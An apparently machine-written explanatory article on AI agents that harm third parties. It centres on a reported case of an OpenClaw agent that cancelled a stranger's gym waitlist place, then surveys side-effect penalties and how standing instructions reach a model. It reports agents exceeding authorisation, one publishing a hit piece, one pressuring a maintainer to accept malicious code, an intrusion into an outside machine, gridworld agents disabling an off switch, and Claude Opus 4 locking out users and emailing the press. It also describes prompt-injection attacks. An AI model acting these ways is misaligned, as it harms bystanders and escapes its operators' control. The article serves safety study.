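# Unintended harm to third parties from the standing instructions and learned policies of AI agents

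## What it means for an AI agent to harm a third party

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or a machine it controls. People use agents to answer email, write programs, make bookings and drive cars. An agent's actions often affect people who never gave it instructions, and sometimes harm them even though nobody intended it. In a minor but widely reported case in Melbourne in April 2026, a man's agent took a stranger off the waiting list for a gym class and then could not put the stranger back.

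### The gym booking

The man was Andrew Bird, whom The Indian Express (2026) identifies as head of AI at an Australian firm. His agent used OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the user's computer. Krebs on Security (2026) says OpenClaw is designed to act without waiting for a prompt and is most useful when it has access to the user's inbox, calendar, programs and chat apps. It relies on a separate language model to decide what to do, and Bird had connected it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He gave the agent instructions over WhatsApp. According to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian summary of BBC reporting, he had already used it for email, his calendar and restaurant reservations.

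In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird first asked the agent to book popular classes, which filled up fast. The agent had direct access to the gym's API, the interface through which the website and other programs communicate with the booking server. The website showed members a limit on how far ahead they could book, but the server did not enforce it. The agent soon reported that it could book Bird in well beyond the limit (by weeks in some accounts, by months in others).

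Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether he could move to the top. The agent cancelled another person's booking and found that the server did not check whose booking it was. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's message: "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1." Bird moved from fourth to third.

Bird told the agent to undo the removal. The agent replied, "I have no way to restore them", then apologized and promised to leave other people's places alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. The stranger would have to rejoin the list. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* adds that this meant rejoining at the back, behind Bird. The same article reports that Bird took first place, which the agent's own message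 contradicts. Bird then had the agent write to the software supplier about the flaw.

The story rests on Bird's account and on messages that ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, published in August. Bird works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports considerable public scepticism for that reason. He has since deleted his blog post without saying why. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, published a notice the next day, but ASD (2026) repeats the ABC report without independently confirming it.

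The best supporting evidence is a re-creation by the security firm Aikido, described in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). Aikido built an imitation gym with the same two weaknesses and held ten conversations with OpenClaw running the same model. The agent bypassed the booking limit in nine of them and cancelled another (invented) member's reservation in two, although nobody had told it to exploit anything. Aikido tested one version of OpenClaw on one imitation gym, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and thought that more reasoning would have produced more refusals. The results therefore don't establish a rate for agents in general, but they make Bird's story believable. The story is useful for sorting out terms even to a reader who doubts it.

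### Who is who, and what guides the agent

Bird was the agent's principal, meaning a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. He was also its operator, the principal who sets the agent up, runs it and so writes its lasting instructions. In a business, the operator and the person making requests are often different. An airline that puts a booking assistant on its website is the operator, while a passenger who types a request is also a principal, within the limits the airline has set. Developers are a separate group. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists Anthropic and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as developers and Bird as the one who deployed the system.

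A third party is anyone other than the agent's principal whom the agent's actions affect. "Bystander" and "outsider" mean the same thing. The stranger was a third party, and so were the gym and its software supplier. It is easy to forget those two because the flaw was in their system, but neither had asked anyone's agent to probe it.

An instruction's scope is the range of situations and actions its author meant it to cover. On any ordinary reading, Bird's question about the waiting list covered things a member may do, such as looking for a second session or asking at the desk. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* notes that people know without being told that wanting a place in a class does not entitle them to remove somebody else from the list. Bird did not state this limit, and the server did not enforce it.

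Bird could move up the waiting list only if somebody ahead of him dropped out or fell behind, so his question involved strangers from the start, and a very careful person might have noticed that. But Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether he was really supposed to tell the agent not to hack or evict anyone when he requested a gym class. That seems a lot to expect of someone making a casual request on a phone.

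A standing instruction is a written rule, role or goal that applies to every task until someone changes it. It may sit in a system prompt (text that the operator places ahead of every conversation), a configuration file or a scheduled job. Willison (2026) reproduces one from an OpenClaw agent that Fernando Irarrázaval set up as a test. It forbids the agent from revealing passwords, running commands or altering its own files on the basis of an email. After reading about the gym case, TechRadar's writer adopted a standing instruction that would have covered it. It tells his agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user, and not to alter anyone else's booking or do anything irreversible without asking.

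When the written instructions don't cover a situation, an agent's behavior depends on its learned policy, which is the tendency to act in certain ways in certain situations that the model acquired in training. An operator cannot read this policy in a file and usually discovers it by watching what the agent does. Anthropic had seen similar behavior before it released Opus 4.6. According to TechRepublic, the company warned in the system card, its report on tests of the model, that Opus 4.6 could be "overly agentic" when writing code or operating a computer, and could take risky steps without first asking permission. Cancelling a stranger's booking to see whether it works fits that description well. In Aikido's ten runs, one model facing the same set of weaknesses cancelled a stranger's reservation twice and left it alone eight times, which is why "tendency" is the right word.

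Agents also develop learned routines, which are habits, notes or procedures that a running agent stores from experience and reuses. The promise to leave other people's places alone became a learned routine only if the software saved it somewhere that later sessions would read. Otherwise it stayed in the WhatsApp chat and did not affect what the agent did the following week. A saved note that the server accepts anybody's cancellations would also have been a learned routine, but a much worse one.

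### How a language model comes to cancel a booking

A language model by itself produces text. In the simplified account of Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, it predicts the next chunk of text again and again until it has a reply. It cannot cancel anything. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, set out what turns it into an agent. A piece of software called the harness converts the model's output into actions and converts the results back into text for the model. Further software, the scaffold, connects it to particular tools, services and stores of memory. Together they run a loop: plan the next step, act, observe what happened, and go round again. ("Plan" describes the kind of text the model produces, as Reid and colleagues are careful to point out, and makes no claim about a mind.)

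In the gym case the loop must have gone roughly as follows, though the intermediate steps are a reconstruction from the agent's messages:

1. Bird's question about the waiting list reached the model as text. The model's output was a plan to look for requests to the server that change a waiting list.
2. The harness sent some such requests, and the answers came back as more text. Among the options was a cancellation.
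3. The model's output was now a cancellation request for the person in first place. The harness sent it.
4. The server reported success. The model wrote Bird a message about it.

A harness handles a request to read a list and a request to delete someone from it in much the same way, by sending and receiving text, unless somebody has built in a distinction. Reid and colleagues note that a harness can include approval checkpoints, where a person must agree before the loop continues. Bird's agent evidently passed through no such checkpoint between the second and third steps.

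The other problem is that the agent learned whether the cancellation would work by carrying it out on the live system. A programmer checking for the same flaw could have made two accounts of his own and used one to cancel the other's place. The agent's test itself caused the harm, because a successful result meant that someone had already lost their place.

Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what people call autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that humans have left. This partly describes the gym case, in which Bird gave the agent an aim but did not specify the means. But the agent could also have filled that blank by reporting, "The gym's system would let me cancel other people, which I assume you don't want." How an agent fills a blank depends on its learned policy, which Bird did not choose.

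### Misuse, hijacking and harm to the user

Harm to a third party is unintended when the principal neither sought nor knowingly accepted it, and nobody else tricked the agent into causing it. Three related problems can look much the same to an outside observer.

In misuse, the principal wants the harm, or foresees it and goes ahead. The incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, classifies the gym case as misuse. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes a system "used and misused", in a passage that the monitor marks as AI-generated. The label fits the cancellation poorly, since Bird had not asked for it and tried to reverse it. The bookings beyond the limit are harder to classify. They also deprived other members of a fair chance at the class, and a principal who has read how such a trick works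 and keeps using it has moved from accident to misuse, so one conversation can contain both.

Hijacking requires an attacker, who plants text where an agent will read it. The agent then follows that text as though its principal had written it, which engineers call prompt injection. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* gives the example of a web page with a hidden prompt that gets a visiting agent to reveal its user's personal data. Irarrázaval's test agent was set up to attract this kind of attack. Willison reports that some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from it, and all of them failed. The model was Opus 4.6, the same one that Bird named. Its resistance to attackers was impressive, at least by that route, but it did not help the person at the top of the waiting list, because nobody was attacking the agent in that case. Defences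 against hijacking and defences against unintended harm are largely separate work.

An agent can also harm its principal. Engadget mentions an assistant that repeatedly deleted a Meta executive's email despite orders to stop. The mechanism may be the same as in the gym case, but the executive had chosen to run the agent and stood to gain from it.

### What outsiders lose

Losing a place on a waiting list is among the mildest harms a third party can suffer. An agent can also damage someone's reputation. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used Python library, after he rejected its code. Agents can waste people's time, too. Live Science reports that during cyber security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, an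 agent invented identities and pressed the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which took up at least some of the maintainer's time. An agent that cancelled a stranger's prepaid, non-refundable booking would cost the stranger money.

One test in January 2026 caused both a loss of privacy and system damage. Opus 4.6 was working through a security exercise that a contractor had wrongly left connected to the internet. The model got into an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information, according to Xakep's *Anthropic* (2026). Agents that control machines can also cause bodily injury. Reid and colleagues count self-driving cars among the systems with the same kind of loop, and a car that misjudges a pedestrian can injure that person.

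The examples differ in setting as well as severity. The AI Security Institute's case and the January intrusion both happened in tests, and the usual safeguards were deliberately turned off for the intrusion. If Bird's account is right, the gym case happened in ordinary use and involved a program anyone can download and a small business that had not agreed to take part in a test.

### Why outsiders are badly placed

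A principal who dislikes what an agent does can reword the instruction, but the gym member did not write it and had no say in its scope.

The member also could not see what had happened, because an agent's log, the record of its steps, belongs to whoever runs the agent. The member could see only that the booking was missing, and IBTimes UK found nothing to suggest that anyone explained why. Bird knew only because the agent happened to mention the cancellation in its message. If it had told him only that he was now third, he would probably have been pleased, and the member would have blamed the website.

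Larger organisations do not reliably fare better. Live Science reports that an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government statistics site on June 18, and that OpenAI took almost three months to notify the government. A company can overlook an intrusion even when it holds the logs. Xakep reports that Anthropic's staff came across the January intrusion only in August, after an earlier review of about 141,000 sessions had missed it.

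An outsider who does find out cannot switch the agent off. Bird could have switched it off at any moment, and the gym could presumably have blocked his account. The member could complain to the gym.

Ordinary prudence does not help third parties much either. ASD's notice sensibly advises individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and review what they do, and advises online services to check who is making a request. People on waiting lists cannot act on either piece of advice. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the incident resulted from the combination of the user's goal, the AI's autonomy and the gym's broken authorisation. The person who lost the booking controlled none of these. Fixing the authorisation would have been enough to save this booking, and the supplier arguably owed its members that fix whether or not agents existed.

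## Objectives that leave bystanders out, and penalties that put them back

Engineers often build an agent by writing an objective, a numerical score for how well things have gone, and running a procedure that searches for the behavior with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a common version of this, the agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually shifts towards behavior that earns more. Whoever writes the reward has to specify what the agent should achieve, but listing everything it should leave alone is much harder because an action might disturb any number of things. A side effect is a change the agent makes in the world that is neither part of its goal nor counted in its score.

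Suppose two plans would finish a job, one scoring 10 but breaking a stranger's window, the other scoring 9.99 and breaking nothing. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will break the window, because the score doesn't count damage to the stranger's property. It would make the same choice if the first plan burned down the house. Amodei and colleagues made this point in 2016, writing that such an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand" (quoted in Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, *Conservative Agency*, 2019).

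The harm is not certain, though. The agent has no reason to break the window if breaking it doesn't help with the task. Bystanders are at risk when what they would lose is useful for the task, which is common when people share a scarce resource.

### When the agent keeps optimising

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a formal version of this observation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a human principal values all of them. The robot's objective, called the proxy, includes only J of them, where J < L. A constraint links the attributes, so raising one leaves less room for others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step, raising the proxy score as far as the constraint allows.

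If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the process would not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others. Compared with the best arrangement, the proxy score rises from 10 to about 14, while total value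 falls from 20 to about 14. In the paper's own simulation, total value rises at first and later drops below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

A stronger theorem in the same paper says that the principal can end up worse off than any level one cares to name. It needs several assumptions:

- The principal always prefers more of every attribute, and more of any attribute always uses up some of the shared room.
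- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and rising costs usually have this effect.
- At least one omitted attribute has a very low floor, so there is a lot to lose.

The second assumption is essential because, without it, a robot could push some incomplete proxy to its limit while the principal's situation kept returning to a tolerable level.

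These conditions are demanding, and the result concerns optimisation that never stops, whereas a booking agent normally stops once it has the booking. In the recommender example, moderate optimisation was beneficial. The theorem is best read as a warning about leaving a capable optimiser running on a fixed, partial objective. It does not estimate how often agents cause harm.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to bystanders, because the omitted attributes are things that the principal values. The mathematics still holds if the principal's utility is read as everybody's, but one of the paper's two remedies then looks much weaker. In that remedy, the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and rewrites the proxy around whatever now matters most. Small steps are then guaranteed to help, provided the robot does not waste resources and the human picks the right attributes.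 A user who is losing something he values has every reason to check and rewrite the proxy, but he may never notice a stranger's loss.

The other remedy is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant while it works, which would protect strangers too. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The penalty methods described below are attempts to approximate this remedy.

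### Externalities and incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied similar problems under the name of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A factory that pays for its coal but not for the soot on its neighbours' washing will produce too much soot, even if everyone who works there is kind. The textbook remedy is to charge the factory for the soot.

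Amodei and colleagues wrote that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it" (quoted in *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021). On this view, what matters is the harm to other people, and reducing side effects is a rough way of reducing that harm.

The other comparison is with incomplete contracts, since no contract can say what should happen in every possible situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that economists attribute this to mistakes, terms that are hard to enforce, and the cost of thinking everything through and writing it down. Designers of objectives also make mistakes, struggle to measure some of what they value, and have limited engineering time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws a related comparison with the economist's principal–agent problem, in which a principal sets incentives for someone whose actions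 they can only partly observe.

The contract comparison suits principals better than bystanders. If a builder does something the contract did not foresee, the client can renegotiate, but a neighbour whose fence the builder knocked down cannot, because the neighbour was never a party to the contract. Even a complete contract, covering everything the client and builder care about, could leave the neighbour unprotected. Similarly, an objective could capture its principal's wishes exactly and still impose externalities on everyone else.

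### A place on a waiting list, in numbers

The textbook remedy is easy to apply to an invented case. Suppose an agent's user is on the waiting list for a full class. Waiting is worth 0.3 to the user, since somebody may drop out. Removing a rival from the list is worth 0.9 to the user, but the rival would lose 1.

If the objective contains only the user's value, the agent removes the rival, because 0.9 is more than 0.3. It would do so even if the rival stood to lose 1,000. Now subtract a penalty equal to the rival's loss multiplied by a weight, w:

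value of removing the rival = 0.9 − w × 1

value of waiting = 0.3

Waiting scores higher than removal once w is greater than 0.6. At a weight of 1, which counts the rival's loss as heavily as the user's gain, removal scores −0.1 and is the worse choice. At a weight of 0.5, the objective counts some of the rival's loss, but the agent still chooses removal, as it would at a weight of 0.

The threshold depends on how well the designer has estimated the loss. If the designer estimated it at 0.5 instead of 1, the weight would have to exceed 1.2. Too large a weight also causes trouble. Suppose a place comes free, taking it is worth 0.9 to the user, and the next person who might have wanted it loses 0.1. With a weight above 6, the agent would pass up the free place and keep waiting. Any weight between 0.6 and 6 gives sensible behavior in both situations, but this margin is comfortable only because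 all the numbers are known.

In practice, nobody has written down the rival's loss or even thought of the rival. Much of the research on side effects has therefore been a search for penalties that work without a list of possible victims.

### Penalties that need no list of harms

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), researchers at the AI company DeepMind, gave the general form of such a penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*:

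total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. A designer has to choose the baseline and how to measure distance from it.

The crudest distance measure counts how many features of the world differ from the baseline. It does not distinguish moving a box from wedging it permanently in a corner. It would be useless for the waiting list, because cancelling a stranger's booking and making one's own each change one entry.

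*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures lost options instead. Let R(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent can get from state x to state y in fewer steps. Then

d = the average, over all states y, of max(0, R(baseline, y) − R(current, y))

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a penalty, and breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger one. In the gym case, the agent could not restore the stranger's booking, so this measure would in principle have distinguished cancelling that booking from making an ordinary one that the user could later give up.

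*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent n extra reward functions, which can be random. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward of that kind that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. In the averaged form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent receives

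task reward − (λ/n) × the sum, over all n goals, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The weight λ plays the same part as β. The idea is that spilled paint gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designer should have written down. Turner and colleagues deliberately penalised gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage an agent from disabling its own off switch, which would make it more able to pursue almost any goal.

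The 2019 version divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the extra goals if it does nothing. Reaching the goal earns 1 but ends the episode, and the agent can then achieve nothing else, so the scaled penalty is exactly λ. Finishing is therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes when λ is above 1.

The third method rewards the agent for leaving possible *future tasks* achievable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add

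β × D × the sum, over possible tasks i, of F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do it starting from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends, and a smaller number before then. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer be asked to put flowers in it, so it loses some of this bonus.

The bonus also gives the agent a reason to take food away from somebody who is about to eat it, since a later task might involve the food. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with a hypothetical agent that has done nothing since the start. A future task counts only to the extent that both could complete it. If the person would otherwise have eaten the food, the agent gains nothing by taking it away. In a world without chance events, this version gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

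### Choosing what to compare with

Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2018 that the baseline was a serious problem, using gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Their agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the team scored them from 0 for the bad behavior to 1 for the ideal.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square and has no need to touch the dish. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8. Agents given a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, with the starting state as the baseline, took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. The sushi was uneaten in the starting state and eating it is irreversible, so a penalty meant as a safeguard gave the agent a reason to harm a bystander by stopping the meal.

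An obvious fix is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. This solved the sushi problem but created another. In a second test, the agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. It scored 0.98 without a penalty, but 0 with the do-nothing baseline and discounted relative reachability (the version in which distant states count for less). The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An office agent with the same flaw might correct an error in a customer's account, get credit, and then restore the error.

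In a 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing *at that step*. When the DeepMind team combined this with a forecast of delayed effects, the sushi and vase problems both disappeared. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties also did almost perfectly in a third test, where the agent had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. An agent with no penalty scored 0 on that test, as did one penalised only for irreversible actions.

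Turner and colleagues ran five gridworld tests of their own. Attainable utility preservation with the step-by-step baseline passed all five, and as few as five random extra goals were enough in the crate test. Relative reachability, with the older baseline, failed two. An ordinary learning agent failed three, jamming a crate into a corner, knocking over a pacing human and disabling its off switch. Encouragingly, the agent using attainable utility preservation learned to walk around the human, though none of its goals was about people. The simulation removed the human from the board on contact, which changed what the agent could achieve afterwards.

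But the step-by-step baseline also fails in some cases. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no incentive to go back and close the door. In their 2018 paper, an agent is driving along a winding road. Doing nothing would mean a crash at almost any moment, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

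For this reason the 2020 paper went back to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. That baseline had led an agent to put the vase back on the belt, and the 2020 experiments did not include that test. No combination of baseline and distance in these papers passes all of their tests and worked examples. Doing nothing is also hard to define for an agent that is already in the middle of something.

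### From toy boards to SafeLife

These early methods also scaled poorly. Exact relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is impossible outside toy environments. In the 2020 future-task experiments, the exact method avoided all side effects on the boards where it could run, but it ran out of memory on the largest. On that board, an agent using a neural network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

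Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. They judged that the existing penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

Turner and colleagues tried it the following year. The agent's task was to create or remove patterns of certain colours, and its reward ignored the green cells. They measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. They used a single extra goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. Most agents trained for five million steps. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

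| Task | Reward | Disturbance of green cells |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the ordinary agent's |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |

This was a real advance on gridworlds, and it's surprising that one more or less arbitrary goal reduced side effects so much. The results were uneven, however, and the researchers tested the agents on their training boards. Training on a larger variety of boards tended to increase side effects, though they stayed below those of the unpenalised agent. Using four or eight extra goals instead of one made the results worse, and the researchers could not explain why. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

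A cruder penalty counted the cells that differed from the starting state. In two of the tasks where only the agent changed anything, an agent with this penalty disturbed less than one using attainable utility preservation, but it also earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

### Low impact and low harm

Even a perfect penalty of this kind would measure the wrong thing for a bystander, because relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks all measure what *the agent* can still do. This is the main criticism made by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. Preserving the agent's options often protects other people's interests too, as with the pacing human, but not always.

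If the agent in the waiting-list example could put the rival back at any time, the removal would be reversible, and relative reachability would penalize it little or not at all. But the class might take place before the agent did so, and the rival would miss it. A penalty on the agent's lost options protects the rival only if those options happen to include getting the rival into that class. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their 2020 paper, noting that effects far from the agent may not show up in its extra goals.

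The opposite mistake is also possible, since a large change may be exactly what everybody wants. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that penalising gains as well as losses can hinder desirable change. And because the penalty compares outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, an agent that watches a preventable disaster unfold incurs no penalty. They defended this in a 2020 paper on the ground that the agent did not cause the outcome. That seems reasonable for a cleaning robot, but less convincing for an agent whose job includes watching for danger.

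The argument for these methods is that they need no information about what anyone wants. A designer who knew the rival's loss could instead subtract it from the agent's objective, as in the waiting-list example.

### Counting other people's prospects

*Be Considerate* takes that more direct route. When the agent reaches the end of its task, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × the expected value of the final state to others

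The "caring coefficients" set how much the agent's reward (α₁) and other people's prospects (α₂) count, and γ discounts the future. The expected value averages over guesses about who might come next and what they might want, so the agent does not need to know exactly who the others are.

One experiment used a workshop in which two agents each had to build a box. They worked at the same time, so the researchers used a version of the formula that adds the other agent's expected reward at every step. There was one key to the factory, and an agent that left with it made the other's job impossible. With α₁ fixed at 1, the first agent learned three different policies depending on α₂:

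| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's behavior | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds are calculated the same way as in the waiting-list example. Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so it becomes worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the first agent gives up 8 so that the second can gain 8, and the total doesn't improve. A very small weight produced nearly all the benefit because the first agent gained so little from selfish behavior compared with what the second lost. The waiting list needed a much larger weight because the user's gain from removing the rival was nearly as large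 as the rival's loss.

Weights can also be unfair, protecting one bystander by making another worse off. In another of the paper's examples, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to the second. With no weight on the owner, the first agent tramples the garden, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10, it builds a fence, which lowers its own reward by 50 and forces the third agent to take the long way too.

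The agent's behavior also depends on how the designer combines several people's interests. When an agent had to leave a toy somewhere for others to use, it left the toy close to most of them under a formula that averaged value across people. Under a formula based on the worst-off person, it chose the spot where the longest walk anyone faced was as short as possible. A third formula subtracted losses but gave no credit for improvements, and the agent left the toy where it was because moving it would have made things worse for somebody. This formula comes closest to "do no harm", but the paper notes that an agent could still offset a harm to one person by undoing a harm to another.

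This approach has the problems that impact penalties were meant to avoid. Someone has to supply plausible guesses about what strangers value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not claim to know how to get realistic ones. Different people's gains and losses have no common scale. The formula can also give an agent a reason never to finish its task, because the agent's effect on others is counted only when it finishes.

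An earlier method, from Bussmann and colleagues' *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), projected some of the agent's own rewards onto bystanders instead of guessing at their values. This works only when their interests resemble the agent's. A survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), noted that existing work had studied a single agent's effects on its environment and listed settings with several agents as a problem for future research.

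### Language-model agents

Few of these penalties seem to be used in today's language-model agents. One obstacle is that attainable utility preservation requires an estimate, for every possible action, of how well the agent could later pursue each extra goal. An agent can learn these estimates by trial and error on a small board. Nobody has them for an agent with access to an inbox and a web browser, which has too many possible states even to list.

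Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the method to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models, and penalise an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. They designed this version to supervise powerful agents, and it would help a bystander only if some overseer's score reflected the bystander's loss.

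Other recent work measures side effects or blocks risky actions from outside the model. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have considered the effects of a language model's tools mostly when evaluating the model. The paper also mentions a guard called POLAR, which blocks hard-to-reverse actions, whereas earlier methods penalized them.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the underlying problem persists. It tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked separately whether each agent finished the job and whether it did anything unauthorised, such as altering the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. Agents did something unauthorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. Every task contained a deliberate trap, so this is not an estimate for everyday use, and not every unauthorised action would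 hurt an outsider. Among models that completed tasks at similar rates, the share of runs with unauthorised actions varied by a factor of 4.7. Ambiguous requests led to violations most often, in 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap.

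## Written instructions that meet cases their authors did not foresee

Most people who set up a language-model agent describe in words what it is for and what it must not do, instead of writing a reward function. This has an advantage over a numerical objective, because a model that has learned from human writing can often infer what an instruction leaves unstated. But the agent may act on the instruction weeks later, in a situation its author never considered.

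### How instructions reach the model

Software can enforce some limits directly, such as a spending cap. A standing instruction usually works differently. It is text, and it affects the agent's actions only by affecting what the model writes next. The model itself retains nothing from one step to the next, so each time round the loop the harness assembles a document and sends the model the whole thing. For a typical agent the document contains, in roughly this order:

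1. The system prompt, with descriptions of the tools the agent can use.
2. Configuration and personality files, which the operator writes or adapts from a template.
3. Notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions.
4. Whatever started the present task. This may be a message from a person or, in a scheduled job, a line that a timer inserts.
5. The record of the task so far, including any web pages and error messages.

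This arrangement is easy to see in OpenClaw, the program in the gym case, because many of the pieces are plain text files in a folder. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character. Others hold working rules and facts about the user, and HEARTBEAT.md lists things to check whenever a timer wakes the agent. An operator can change the agent's behavior by adding a sentence in English to one of these files.

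A model has to infer how much weight to give each piece of text it receives. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above a user's message, and both above the contents of a web page. That ranking helps when two pieces conflict, but it can't settle a case that none of them mentions. The closest thing to guidance may then be a remark about tone that the operator wrote with chat in mind.

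The model interprets its instructions again at every step, using the full text of the task so far. By the fortieth step, most of that text may concern an obstacle or an argument, so the same rule can lead to a cautious action early in a task and a reckless one later. In a scheduled job, both actions may happen with nobody watching. Some agents can also edit their own instruction files, so the agent itself may have written the rule.

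### Lists of forbidden things

Operators often write their limits as a denylist, which forbids only the things it lists. Suppose a park notice forbids dogs, bicycles and ball games, and a visitor wants to light a bonfire. Bonfires are allowed if he reads the list as complete, but clearly not if he reads it as examples of what annoys other visitors. Most people read it the second way without noticing that they have made a choice, because they know what parks are for.

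Language models, like people, can often work out what an instruction's author would want in a case it doesn't mention. But a detailed list of prohibitions encourages them to treat anything it omits as allowed, because the more carefully an author itemises what is forbidden, the more an omission looks deliberate. An allowlist, which permits only the actions it names, errs by forbidding too much. For example, an agent permitted only to read pages could not click even a harmless button.

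A denylist also doesn't specify which of the remaining actions the agent should take. The agent's goal usually narrows the choice, as does any description of its character. Anthropic found an example when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes the company's system card on scenarios in which users were committing egregious wrongdoing. If the model had command-line access and its system prompt included something like "take initiative", it frequently took very bold action, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to the press and the police.

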